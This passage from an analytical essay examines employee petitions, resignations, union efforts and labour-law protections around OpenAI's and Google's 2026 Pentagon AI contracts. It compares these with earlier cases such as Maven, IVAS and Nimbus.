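| 27 April | Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | More than 600 | 0.3% |
| Early May | The same letter | About 1,000 | 0.5% |

The shares are based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and an estimated fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. The count for 28 February comes from WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. It is plausible because Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* had already counted more than 450 signers, and *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 ten days later. Even at its largest, the spring protest at Google drew a far smaller share of staff than the 4.7% who signed over Maven. But many of the signers worked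 on AI, so they made up a larger share of the people who build the models than of staff overall.

The letter to Dean was a separate effort by Google's AI staff. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100 signers, and the letter's organiser later counted about 250. The signers asked Google not to let its Gemini models be used for surveillance of American citizens or in autonomous weapons that lack human oversight.

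Workers and organisers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies also urged the industry to limit or reject such contracts, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Amazon and Microsoft later agreed to terms similar to OpenAI's.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The brief probably had little influence on Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic in August, which relied heavily on the government's own documents. It had a clearer effect on the Pentagon's opinion of Google.

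### What changed in OpenAI's contract

The open letter did not stop OpenAI from signing a deal on 27 February, about a day after the first signatures. OpenAI could argue that it had done what the signers asked, because it claimed to share Anthropic's red lines and to have protected them in the contract. Many critics disagreed, and by Monday 2 March OpenAI had renegotiated.

The amendment extended the limit on surveillance to personal data bought from brokers. It left the other published terms unchanged, including the clause on autonomous weapons.

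The two sentences OpenAI published as the new contract language do not mention the promised exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained the exclusion. He pointed out that such an exclusion would seemingly keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis for the war against Iran. Carson is not neutral, since Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

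Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in an internal post that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But employees were only one source of pressure. Altman and other executives had spent the weekend defending the deal on social media, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman had tried to answer thousands of questions himself. Some customers were also boycotting ChatGPT.

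The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree to the amendment, since it gave up little and gained an answer to its critics. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

The changes match the public criticism better than they match the letter. The signers had objected to both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI renegotiated only the surveillance terms, which had drawn most of the backlash. Staff pressure may have made Altman act faster, but 93 signatures are unlikely to have been enough without the public outcry.

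The letter was already circulating when OpenAI signed, which weakens the comparison. Some of the February limits might have been a response to staff, but neither side has published the drafts that would show whether they were.

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation came too late to explain the amendment. She had led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work since November 2024. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported on 8 March that she had left on "principle". She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman had already admitted to rushing, so they partly agreed about the process. OpenAI's published account of the contract shows no further change after she left.

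### One engineer's campaign at Google

Google took two months longer to sign, which gave its employees time to try more than a petition. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes one attempt in detail. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, began his campaign in January. After immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and tried to stop the sales. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to drop their limits.

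Turner expected petitions, sit-ins and even a hundred resignations to fail, partly because Google had already ignored a large petition about the immigration agencies. He thought Pichai would respond only to the loss of people the company could hardly replace, and he settled on Dean. Dean was Google's 30th employee, helped lead Gemini, and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner preferred one such person to a group because management could break up a group by offering some of its members large bonuses.

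Turner first wrote to Dean in February, and Dean suggested emailing Pichai, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the head of the cloud business, Thomas Kurian. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March.

Turner also sought support outside Google. At an AI ethics conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked two prominent researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to speak out. Bengio's office declined. Russell agreed to try, and the association running the conference promised to poll its members on a statement, but by Turner's account neither the poll nor the statement followed.

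The next day he posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel urging Google to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he privately asked them to sign the letter to Dean. He later regretted that the letter asked to protect only Americans from surveillance. He had chosen that wording to match Anthropic's red lines, but came to think he had conceded too much before any negotiation began.

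### The proposed framework

Turner wanted Dean to take Pichai more than a general objection, which Google could meet with a contract that only looked better. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, which he later published as *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts*. The first of its two parts was contract language that would forbid untargeted profiling of people and targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence.

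The second part was an internal review body to advise on government contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint its seven members, two of them from the cloud business that sells to governments. Members would step aside only from deals they had worked on, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days. It would advise Dean and Pichai privately and could not veto a deal, but any decision to overrule it would appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. To abolish the body, the company would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

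Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge without needing anyone's consent. His framework would still have let Google change its policy, but the company's AI staff would have found out. The framework was much more modest than the external ethics board Microsoft employees had demanded over HoloLens, so a company might have been more likely to accept it. Specialists in military and surveillance law reviewed the text, and one called it "actually pretty good".

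At lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not reply at first. One later passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. Turner reminded the senior staff that the Pentagon's deadline for new contract terms was 8 July, and again got no answer. Google signed in late April. As far as Turner knows, nobody finished the evaluation.

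Senior managers had assured him through March that Google would not accept an "any lawful use" clause. He circulated a memo correctly predicting that it would, citing, among other things, the company's dependence on government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases.

### The effect on the Pentagon

Turner's campaign may have affected the Pentagon more than Google. He had helped recruit 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, and asked Dean to sign it too. On 18 March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven in 2018. According to a former official, the brief added to their concerns, and some in the administration feared Google might "bow out again".

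This is good evidence that the Maven protest still had some effect eight years later. It is weaker evidence that staff pressure helped in 2026, because the Pentagon's hesitation did not stop the deal. The hesitation may even have made the terms worse from the employees' point of view, since a customer that expects a supplier to withdraw has more reason to insist that the supplier cannot interfere. No public document shows this, but it would fit the contract Google accepted.

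Turner's account is one-sided, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of people. His inference that Dean never threatened to leave is also questionable. He reasons that such a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract, but Google might have accepted the risk of losing Dean rather than the risk of being designated like Anthropic. Turner himself thinks the Pentagon would have refused his terms, in which case Google could only sign or walk away.

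Dean did leave Google in August, to found a startup with other leading researchers. He said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, which suggests that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. Turner credits Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. News of the departure broke minutes after Google told staff that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links the upheaval at DeepMind to these problems.

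### The letter to Pichai

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the group included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

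The signers' main argument was that Google could not see how the military used its models on a classified network with no outside connection, so any promise about weapons or surveillance would depend on trust, as reported in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. This is a stronger argument than a general objection to military customers, and it would apply even to a contract with good limits. It also led the signers to demand a ban on all classified work, which was much broader than Anthropic's red lines. Turner thought this was the wrong line, but signed because he preferred it to having none.

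The letter almost certainly came too late to stop the deal. Turner dates the first report that Google had signed to the same day, and he learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that another memo had discussed military partnerships without acknowledging the agreement, and that some colleagues did not know about the agreement. The researcher also said about a thousand people had signed the letter, so it kept gaining signatures after the deal was made. The letter's organisers said that "Maven is not over", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

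Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract appeared weaker than OpenAI's both in its wording on surveillance and in its treatment of technical safeguards. By his reading, Google must remove a safeguard if it blocks something lawful that the government wants to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its guarantees.

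Google's contract mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons. The staff letters might be the reason, but Google would probably have wanted some wording on each even without them. Both subjects had dominated the public argument for two months, and OpenAI had already put limits on them in its own contract.

Google did stop bidding for one military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and Turner counts this in the company's favour. But he points out that reviewers need to know what the customer intends. Google cannot tell from a contract for any lawful purpose whether a particular use involves a weapon.

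### Resignations and the union drive

Turner left over the deal. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, Mayrhofer wrote that management had lost its moral compass, and he also objected to the company's retreat from its climate goals. He worked out his notice until 31 August. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the deal.

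Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's Nimbus contract with Israel. She describes her projects as "building the nice face of the devil" in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

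Some HoloLens engineers had made a similar complaint, but they could point to the headset as the place where their civilian work entered a weapon. Liguori could feel implicated without having contributed to Gemini, because her objection was partly to the company's reputation and her own part in improving it. Moving to another team, as Brad Smith had offered in 2018, would not have helped her.

Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. That was a real concession, but it did not change the Pentagon contract.

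Other DeepMind employees in Britain sought union recognition. In May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff connected to the London office. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Computer Weekly reported that 98% of votes backed the move, but only CWU members at DeepMind took part. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage and that the company valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

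Later that month Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The CWU welcomed the talks, but they were about recognition, and Google did not offer to reopen the contract.

### Why Anthropic's staff had less to ask for

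Management's position explains the differences between the companies better than the number of signatures does. OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed Anthropic's red lines before signing, so critics could accuse them of breaking their word. OpenAI had also published enough of the contract for outsiders to find its gaps. Google's leaders had withdrawn their pledge on weapons a year earlier and said very little about the negotiations. More employees signed letters at Google than at OpenAI, but they had no recent promise to hold the company to. Google's contract drew less public criticism than OpenAI's, even though legal experts thought its terms were weaker.

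At Anthropic, management had written the two limits into the military's terms before the dispute and kept them when the Pentagon threatened the company. On 26 February, when Amodei publicly refused to drop them, "We Will Not Be Divided" had about 200 signers, all from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's employees did not need to petition for limits that their chief executive was already defending. He may have worried that some employees would leave if he gave way, but no public evidence shows that this influenced him.

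They still depended on management. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and by January its terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Like the signers at Google, an employee who objected to those operations would have had to persuade executives who had already agreed to them.

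## What gives staff leverage over a deal, and what weakens it?

A petition changes a decision only if management expects ignoring it to do the company more harm than granting it. The signatures matter only as a warning that staff may leave, recruits may go elsewhere, the work may run late, customers may take offence, or somebody may show that the company has broken its own rules.

A rough calculation suggests why this warning carried more weight at Google in 2018 than at Microsoft a year later. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes New York Times figures of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists with little or no industry experience. If replacing each specialist costs $500,000, the dozen or so resignations over Maven would have cost Google about $6 million, two thirds of the $9 million it told staff the contract was worth. Fifty resignations over IVAS would have cost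 Microsoft $25 million, about 5% of the value of the prototype agreement. This estimate leaves out bad publicity, which strengthens the staff's position, and the larger follow-on contracts both companies hoped for, which gave management a reason to hold out.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. The possibility of exit gives voice its force, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to leave first. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to complain had switched.

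The same thing can happen in a technology company. Each engineer who resigned over the Pentagon deals of 2026 left one fewer critic inside. Alex Turner's plan at Google relied on Jeff Dean threatening to leave, and the threat would have been most useful before Dean carried it out. Brad Smith's offer of "talent mobility" at Microsoft was considerate, but it let engineers easily leave a military project without leaving the company, so it probably reduced the pressure on management.

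Belfield applied Hirschman's idea to AI staff, using five conditions from labour economics. He thought four of them favoured the staff:

- their companies' products need constant upkeep and public goodwill
- the work depends on people who are hard to replace
- demand for those people exceeds supply
- they seem willing to act together.

The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield was cautious about how long the staff's advantages would last, because he expected universities to train many more AI specialists. Estimates of the existing number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000.

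He also suggested that staff might be "veto players", meaning that military AI could go ahead only if the government, management and employees all agreed. But OpenAI and Google both signed deals in 2026 over their employees' objections, which counts against this. Employees who are hard to replace can give management a reason to refuse a deal, but management can still sign it.

The best evidence that scarcity gives staff leverage comes from a protest much smaller than the Maven letter. In June 2018 nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates computers from outside networks. It would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, according to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024). Four months later Google dropped out of JEDI, partly because it lacked some of the required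 security certifications. It is unclear how much the refusal contributed. But the nine withheld work the company needed, whereas most petitioners only hint that they might.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan catalogued more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. Of the 25 that involved AI, ten opposed specific contracts. They found that workers justified their demands in three main ways: the system harms them, they should have a say over what they make, or they know its faults from working closely with it. They put the HoloLens letter in the second group. The third argument is often harder for management to dismiss, because it doesn't require agreement about war. In 1986, for example, 14 employees of AT&T and 30 outside computer scientists told President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would contain too many errors to rely on. Anthropic made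 the same kind of argument when it objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons.

The catalogue relies on press reports, mostly in English, so it misses any contract that a manager quietly dropped for fear of a protest. Staff may have more influence than the public cases suggest, though nobody can say how much.

### What AI staff think of military work

The most relevant survey comes from *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 replies. Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, about 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative.

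The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer was considering bidding for. One contract, very close to IVAS, was to use machine learning to make soldiers more effective through augmented-reality headsets. Only 19 people read the version about American forces, and eight of them (42%) were willing to work on it, compared with 86% for a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States.

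When the researchers asked what respondents would do if their employer bid, the most common answer for the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them. Very few people in any group said they would protest publicly or resign. A manager could reasonably conclude that most objectors would just ask for other work. Belfield cites a small British survey that suggests resignation is more common. In it, 16% of people in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. That survey asked about past behaviour and about harm in general, so both results may be right.

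The CSET survey's 4% response rate makes all its percentages doubtful. The respondents resembled the wider group in city and employer size, but Aiken and colleagues warn that the respondents' attitudes may have differed. The survey also predates the war in Gaza and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the abstract of a 2022 survey report, reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books (2022), most American AI experts did not oppose the Pentagon's basic mission or many military uses of AI.

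More recent polls seem to have asked the public instead of AI staff. In February 2026, 67% of 1,976 American adults said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even when the government disagrees, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). That shows public support for limits in general, but not what engineers at OpenAI or Google want.

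### Whom a petition speaks for

These surveys support a serious objection to staff pressure, which is that a petition records only the people who agree with it, and they may not represent their colleagues. As of early March 2026, 691 employees at Google and 96 at OpenAI had signed the joint letter against the Pentagon's demands, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. About 99% of each company's staff had not signed. FedScoop attributed the idea of a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon to a "vocal minority", and the CSET figures suggest that supporters of military work may well outnumber opponents.

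The signers were also not elected to speak for their colleagues. An engineer who is proud to build equipment for soldiers has as much claim to be heard as one who is ashamed of it, but may find it awkward to speak up while colleagues are circulating a letter about war profiteering. Employees also don't always push for restraint. Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel seem to have put the military customer's interests ahead of the company's rules.

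How much a low signature count weakens a petition depends on what the petitioners want. Employees need no mandate to ask not to work on a weapon themselves, but those who ask the company to cancel the contract are trying to decide for their colleagues too, and signatures from 0.2% of staff are a poor basis for that. The HoloLens letter made both requests. The silence of other employees doesn't show that they support the contract, because some stay quiet out of fear or indifference. Management could find out more with an anonymous survey of the team doing the work, though it would have to be willing to publish an unwelcome result.

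An unrepresentative group can still be right about a fact. If ten people show that a customer is breaking the company's rules, it doesn't matter that thousands of others never noticed.

### When American law protects a protest

American employees have a right to act together for "mutual aid or protection" under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law on collective bargaining. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Signals Continued Expansion Employee Rights* explains that the right applies whether or not the workplace has a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the right can extend to political causes beyond the employer's control, but that at some point the link to employees' interests becomes too weak for the right to apply.

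The law clearly protects a demand for higher pay, but a demand to drop a customer is at best a borderline case. In July 2026 lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, concluded that Microsoft had acted lawfully in dismissing two employees over their October 2024 vigil, because the protest's connection to workplace concerns was too tenuous, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). They reached this conclusion even though the campaign's petition had also asked Microsoft to protect employees who spoke up for Palestinians, which is much closer to a working condition.

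The lawyers' memo is also somewhat better for petitions than the result suggests. The NLRB noted that the employee who brought the case had faced no action from Microsoft for launching the campaign or distributing its petition. The dispute was about the event on campus, so the lawyers did not have to decide whether a company may dismiss someone just for signing a petition.

A contract can determine what an engineer spends the day building, as IVAS did for the HoloLens team. Redmond (2026), who handles labour policy for the US Chamber of Commerce, described the case as one about social causes unrelated to the workplace, but that is too simple for engineers whose own work goes to the customer. Employees who jointly asked for notice of military work, or for a right to decline it without losing pay, would probably have a better legal claim than employees who asked the company to cancel the contract,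 which makes cancellation the riskier demand.

The opinion came from lawyers under the board's general counsel and is not a ruling by the board. The general counsel decides which cases to prosecute, and that official's views change with the administration. In 2021 the general counsel's office called for vigorous enforcement of the right to mutual aid or protection. A later general counsel rescinded that guidance on 14 February 2025, according to the list in NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*. Hugh Murray, a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently.

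Google's earlier cases support his view. In 2019 the company dismissed several activists, including Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, for what it said were breaches of data security. In December 2020 the NLRB filed a complaint accusing Google of spying on workers and illegally firing Berland and Spiers (Fortune, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, NLRB says*, 2020). Berland settled on undisclosed terms in July 2021. That September the board's lawyers argued at trial that, among other things, Google had fired people for protesting against its work with the border agency (Fortune, *Google settles employee fired over activism*, 2021). They were treating a protest about a customer as protected, which their successors refused to do for Microsoft's staff.

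About 50 Google workers filed another complaint in April 2024, after the sit-ins over Nimbus, according to KXLF's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. They wanted their jobs back, back pay and a promise of no further retaliation, HR Dive reported. More than two years later, no outcome appears to be public. Even a worker with a good case may wait for a decision until long after the company has signed the deal and delivered the work.

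Amazon's tech workers had an easier legal argument because their cause was other employees' working conditions, which labor law is mainly about. Amazon fired two of them after they publicly supported the company's warehouse staff, and the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers recommended a complaint. Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021).

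Workers can also lose legal protection by occupying an executive's office, even if a letter on the same subject would be protected. The National Labor Relations Board became stricter about conduct in September 2026, when its Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

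### How British law differs

Many of DeepMind's staff work in London, where individual employees have more protection than in the United States but collective action has similar limits. A British union can call a lawful strike only over a "trade dispute", which must be wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions, duties or dismissals. A strike to make Google stop working for the Pentagon would probably fall outside that definition. Like American petitioners, a union would have a better chance if it framed the dispute around its members' own duties.

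A British employer, unlike most American ones, needs a fair reason to dismiss an employee who has completed a qualifying period. That period does not apply when the main reason for the dismissal is the employee's political opinions, but the employee must still show that the dismissal was unfair. British law also protects whistle-blowers who reasonably believe they are disclosing, in the public interest, a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, and no contract can validly prevent such a disclosure. These protections give staff little help against a lawful military contract that the company has announced.

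### Secrecy, gagging terms and tied hands

Staff can object only to what they know about. Just 17% of the CSET respondents always knew who was funding their projects. Hossam Nasr, one of the two organisers Microsoft dismissed over the vigil, worked on Azure without knowing that the Israeli military used it, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

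Staff find it much harder to influence a deal when the work is classified. An engineer without a security clearance cannot find out what the military is doing with a model, and one with a clearance may face prosecution for telling colleagues. Staff therefore have to object before the work begins, based on whatever they can learn about the contract. Google employees tried this in April 2026, asking the company to refuse a deal whose terms most of them had never seen.

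Non-disclosure agreements can keep employees quiet after they leave, as Belfield pointed out. Non-disparagement terms can also forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public. Such terms make a resignation less damaging to the company, because customers and recruits have nothing to react to when someone leaves quietly.

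Fear of dismissal also weakens petitions. The 2021 Nimbus letter was anonymous, which protected the signers but meant their managers couldn't tell whether anyone important was thinking of leaving.

A company can also give up the power to grant what its staff ask for. Abdalla (2025) argues in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that protests at Google and Microsoft now succeed less often, partly because of retaliation and partly because contracts contain clauses that forbid cancelling under pressure from workers. The reported terms of Nimbus are an example. Once management has signed such a clause, giving in to staff means breaking a contract, so a protest has to do the company far more harm before giving in is worthwhile. It is plausible that protests now succeed less often, but Abdalla's data do not establish this, because he recorded the workers' actions and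 their dates but not whether the actions succeeded.

### Comparing the cases

The shares below use the same signature counts as before, except that OpenAI's uses the slightly later figure of 96. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give higher totals of 5,000 for Maven and 290 for IVAS, which would raise the shares to about 6% and 0.22% without changing the order. The scarcity ratings are judgements based on the kind of work, since nobody has measured scarcity.

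| Case | Staff who signed | Scarcity of skills | Size of deal | Existing written rule | Other suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Google, 2018) | 4.7% | High | $9 million, with hopes of much more | None | Yes | Google let the contract expire |
| IVAS (Microsoft, 2019) | 0.2% | Mixed | $479 million, later up to $21.9 billion | None on weapons | Yes | Microsoft kept the contract |
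| Nimbus (Google, 2021–2024) | 0.06% | Moderate | About $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | AI Principles, with no limit on cloud services | Yes | Google kept the contract |
| Israeli military (Microsoft, 2025) | 0.9% | Moderate | Not public | Ban on mass surveillance | Yes | Microsoft cut some services to one unit |
| Pentagon (OpenAI, 2026) | About 1% or more | High | Not public | Leaders' public promise to keep two red lines | Yes | OpenAI obtained a stronger surveillance clause |
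| Pentagon (Google, 2026) | 0.5% | High | Not public | Weapons pledge withdrawn in 2025 | Yes | Google signed without binding limits |

The share of staff who signed matches the outcomes surprisingly well. The protest with the highest share won the most, the next two won something and the rest won nothing. But outside pressure probably did more than the staff to win those two partial successes. The pattern also fails to hold if the 2024 DeepMind letter is included, because about 5% of the laboratory signed it and it won nothing. People may also be more willing to sign when they think management will listen, in which case a high share is partly a sign of likely success rather than a cause of it.

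The best explanation for staff success is that the companies had little to give up. Google gave up a small contract, Microsoft stopped providing services to one unit, and OpenAI renegotiated a clause. No company in the table abandoned a deal known to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's withdrawal from JEDI is a weak counterexample, because Google could well have lost that competition anyway.

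A written rule clearly helped staff in one case, at Microsoft in 2025, and OpenAI's public promise helped in a similar way. Google's staff won their protest over Maven without a rule. When they protested over Nimbus, there was a rule, but it did not cover the service. A rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, but it seems to help when it covers the exact use and someone can prove it was broken.

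Scarce skills do not explain why OpenAI changed its position and Google did not, because both employ people whom rivals badly want. Such skills may matter only when the people who have them refuse specific work or credibly threaten to leave, and the evidence for that is mostly the nine engineers in 2018. Every customer had other suppliers available, so that cannot explain the differences either, but it does explain why a successful protest usually changed who did the work without stopping the military from getting it.

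### Layoffs and AI-written code

Technology workers have less job security than they did in 2019. In January 2023 alone, Google announced about 12,000 job cuts and Microsoft 10,000. Engineers who have watched colleagues search for work for months may be less willing to sign a protest letter than those who expect to find another job within weeks.

Layoffs cannot fully explain why protests weakened. Abdalla found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers up to March 2025, and they peaked in the late 2010s, before the large layoffs. Google was also already firing activists in 2019. Abdalla acknowledges that the later decline may partly reflect what newspapers chose to cover.

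AI-written code could weaken staff leverage more in the long run. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a company that loses some ordinary programmers can probably finish a project with fewer replacements. Nearly half of the Army's early spending on Microsoft's IVAS work went to programming. On a similar project today, a small, willing team might be able to continue without the objectors, which would weaken the threat of delay.

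The few people who decide what to build and how to train the models have more leverage. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, a 2025 position paper, treats some AI workers as geopolitical actors, and Google's efforts to keep Dean show how much one of them can be worth. If automation continues, leverage will probably shift from the thousands who might sign a petition to a few dozen senior researchers. That would strengthen the objection about representation, since those researchers are even less typical of the workforce and often own enough of the company to profit from the deal.

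Automation does much less to prevent leaks, because a leak requires only one person who has seen the documents and is willing to take the risk, regardless of how many colleagues agree or how hard that person is to replace. Whistle-blowing and anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions Abdalla counted, the same share as petitions and other quiet internal protests.
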